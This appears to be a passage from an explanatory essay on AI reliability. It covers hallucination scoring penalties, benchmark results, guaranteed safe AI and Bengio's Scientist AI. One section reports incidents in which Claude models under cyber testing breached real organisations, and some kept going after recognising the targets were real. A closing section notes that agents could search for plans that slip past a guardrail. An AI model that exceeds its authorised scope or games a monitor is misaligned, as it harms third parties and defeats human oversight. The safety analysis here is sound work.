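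Examiners can change this with a penalty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

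*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Worth answering above | Cautious model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | **70** |
| 1 | 50% | **60** | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | **60** | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | **60** | −200 |

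The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2. No single penalty suits every purpose, since a wrong answer about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the penalty to be included in each question, so that a model can guess when an error would do little harm and abstain when it would do a lot.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. They had each of four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a company that cared only about accuracy would reject the method. The method also can't catch an error that a model makes both times, just as comparing the braking networks can't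 reveal the danger of ice.

### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions that penalises errors. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer cancels out one right answer. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero.

Scores have since risen a great deal, according to successive versions of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The table shows the highest index at three points in 2026, along with results for the model that gave the most right answers. The percentages of wrong answers follow from that model's accuracy and index.

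| 2026 | Highest index | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Early September | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Autumn | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

Artificial Analysis calls the figure in the last column the hallucination rate. It can be misleading on its own, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B.

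These figures don't show whether the models are well calibrated. In the autumn, Claude Fable 5.1 was right about 76% of the time when it gave a full answer, which is consistent with answering only when it was more than 50% confident. But those answers would be far too risky in work where errors do serious harm. With a penalty of 9 points per error, they would earn about −130 points per 100 questions.

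Better models will answer more questions correctly, but they will still need to abstain from some. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. An examiner can include such questions in a test, but a deployed model also has to recognise unanswerable questions that the examiner didn't think of.

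### Mistaking the real world for a test

An AI system that acts on a computer network can do harm if it is wrong about where it is. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models, while being tested for hacking ability, had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, noted that OpenAI had disclosed a break-in by its own models days earlier.

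According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm had left them with access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had reached one of the affected organisations.

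The three models interpreted the evidence differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached one organisation in four runs. In all four, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the target was real, but it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed a date in 2026, and it never revisited that conclusion.
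- An internal research model treated real computers as part of the exercise for most of its run. It stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a comparison of three isolated incidents. It first described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had been following instructions under a false belief. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two preliminary explanations. The models may have interpreted the evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it internet access beforehand, so a false belief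 that it was offline can't explain that case.

A system can be nearly sure that it is in a simulation and still have good reason to stop an attack exercise. Suppose it starts out 99.9% sure, then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely in the real world. By Bayes' rule, it should still be about 98% sure. But if completing the exercise is worth 1 unit and a real attack does 1,000 units of harm, the remaining 2% chance represents an expected harm of about 20 units, so the system should stop.

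Realistic tests make the error harder to detect, because simulated targets also look real, so a target's appearance is weak evidence that it is real. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems they could target. A rule against touching outside systems still applies when the model is wrong about whether it can reach them.

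### Proofs about a world model

Some researchers want proof that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. David Dalrymple and his co-authors call this approach guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model of the AI system's surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states in mathematical terms which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

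They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and powerful AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe. Testing alone can't show this for every situation, but a proof covers every case the model includes.

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began a £59 million programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop tools for this approach. The verifier has probably benefited most from recent progress in AI. AI systems can now write formal proofs far longer than most people could, as OpenAI's Lean proofs show. But this ability doesn't provide an accurate model of a city or a definition of harm.

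The main objection is that a proof about a model covers only the parts of the world that the model covers. In 2009 engineers completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, did what its specification required. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that read secrets from a computer through timing effects inside its processor. The seL4 proof was still correct, but it didn't cover those effects, so it couldn't rule out the attacks.

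Suppose engineers prove that, if their model is right, an AI system operating a flood barrier has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a flood each year. They think there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case the chance of a flood would be one in 100. The overall limit is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 1,700. Improving the proof until the first figure was zero would only lower the limit to one in 2,000, so they would do better to look for what the model leaves out.

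Engineers can reduce this risk by using models that allow for a wide range of behaviour, and by having a simple backup take over when the river does something the model rules out. They can also prove more modest claims, as with Carey's shutdown module. Proving that a small program always cuts the power requires a much smaller model than proving that an AI system will never do harm. The barrier's backup, however, has to act before the flood, and cutting the power may leave the gates open.

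### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors want to build a system that explains the world but doesn't act in it. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that agents trained to imitate or please people may acquire goals that nobody intended, including self-preservation. Their alternative, Scientist AI, has a world model that generates theories to explain the data and a separate part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI.

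Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm and blocking it if the probability is too high. Suppose one theory is 90% likely to be true and gives an action a 0.1% chance of doing harm, while a rival theory is 10% likely to be true and gives it a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action. A guardrail that used only the more probable theory would allow it. Like the uncertainty penalties that some planners use, this method makes the system more cautious when its theories make different predictions.

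Neither method helps with a danger that every theory omits. However, Bengio's system is meant to keep generating new theories, which should help more than averaging over a fixed list. People would also still have to decide what counts as harm.

Keeping the system from acting removes some dangers, but people and agents will act on its answers. Companies may also prefer agents because they can do more work without supervision. An agent could search for plans that the guardrail wrongly allows, which is another form of the optimiser's curse. If each harmful plan has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting past the guardrail, an agent that tries a million will find about a hundred that do. The guardrail is much safer if the agent can't keep submitting plans until one passes.
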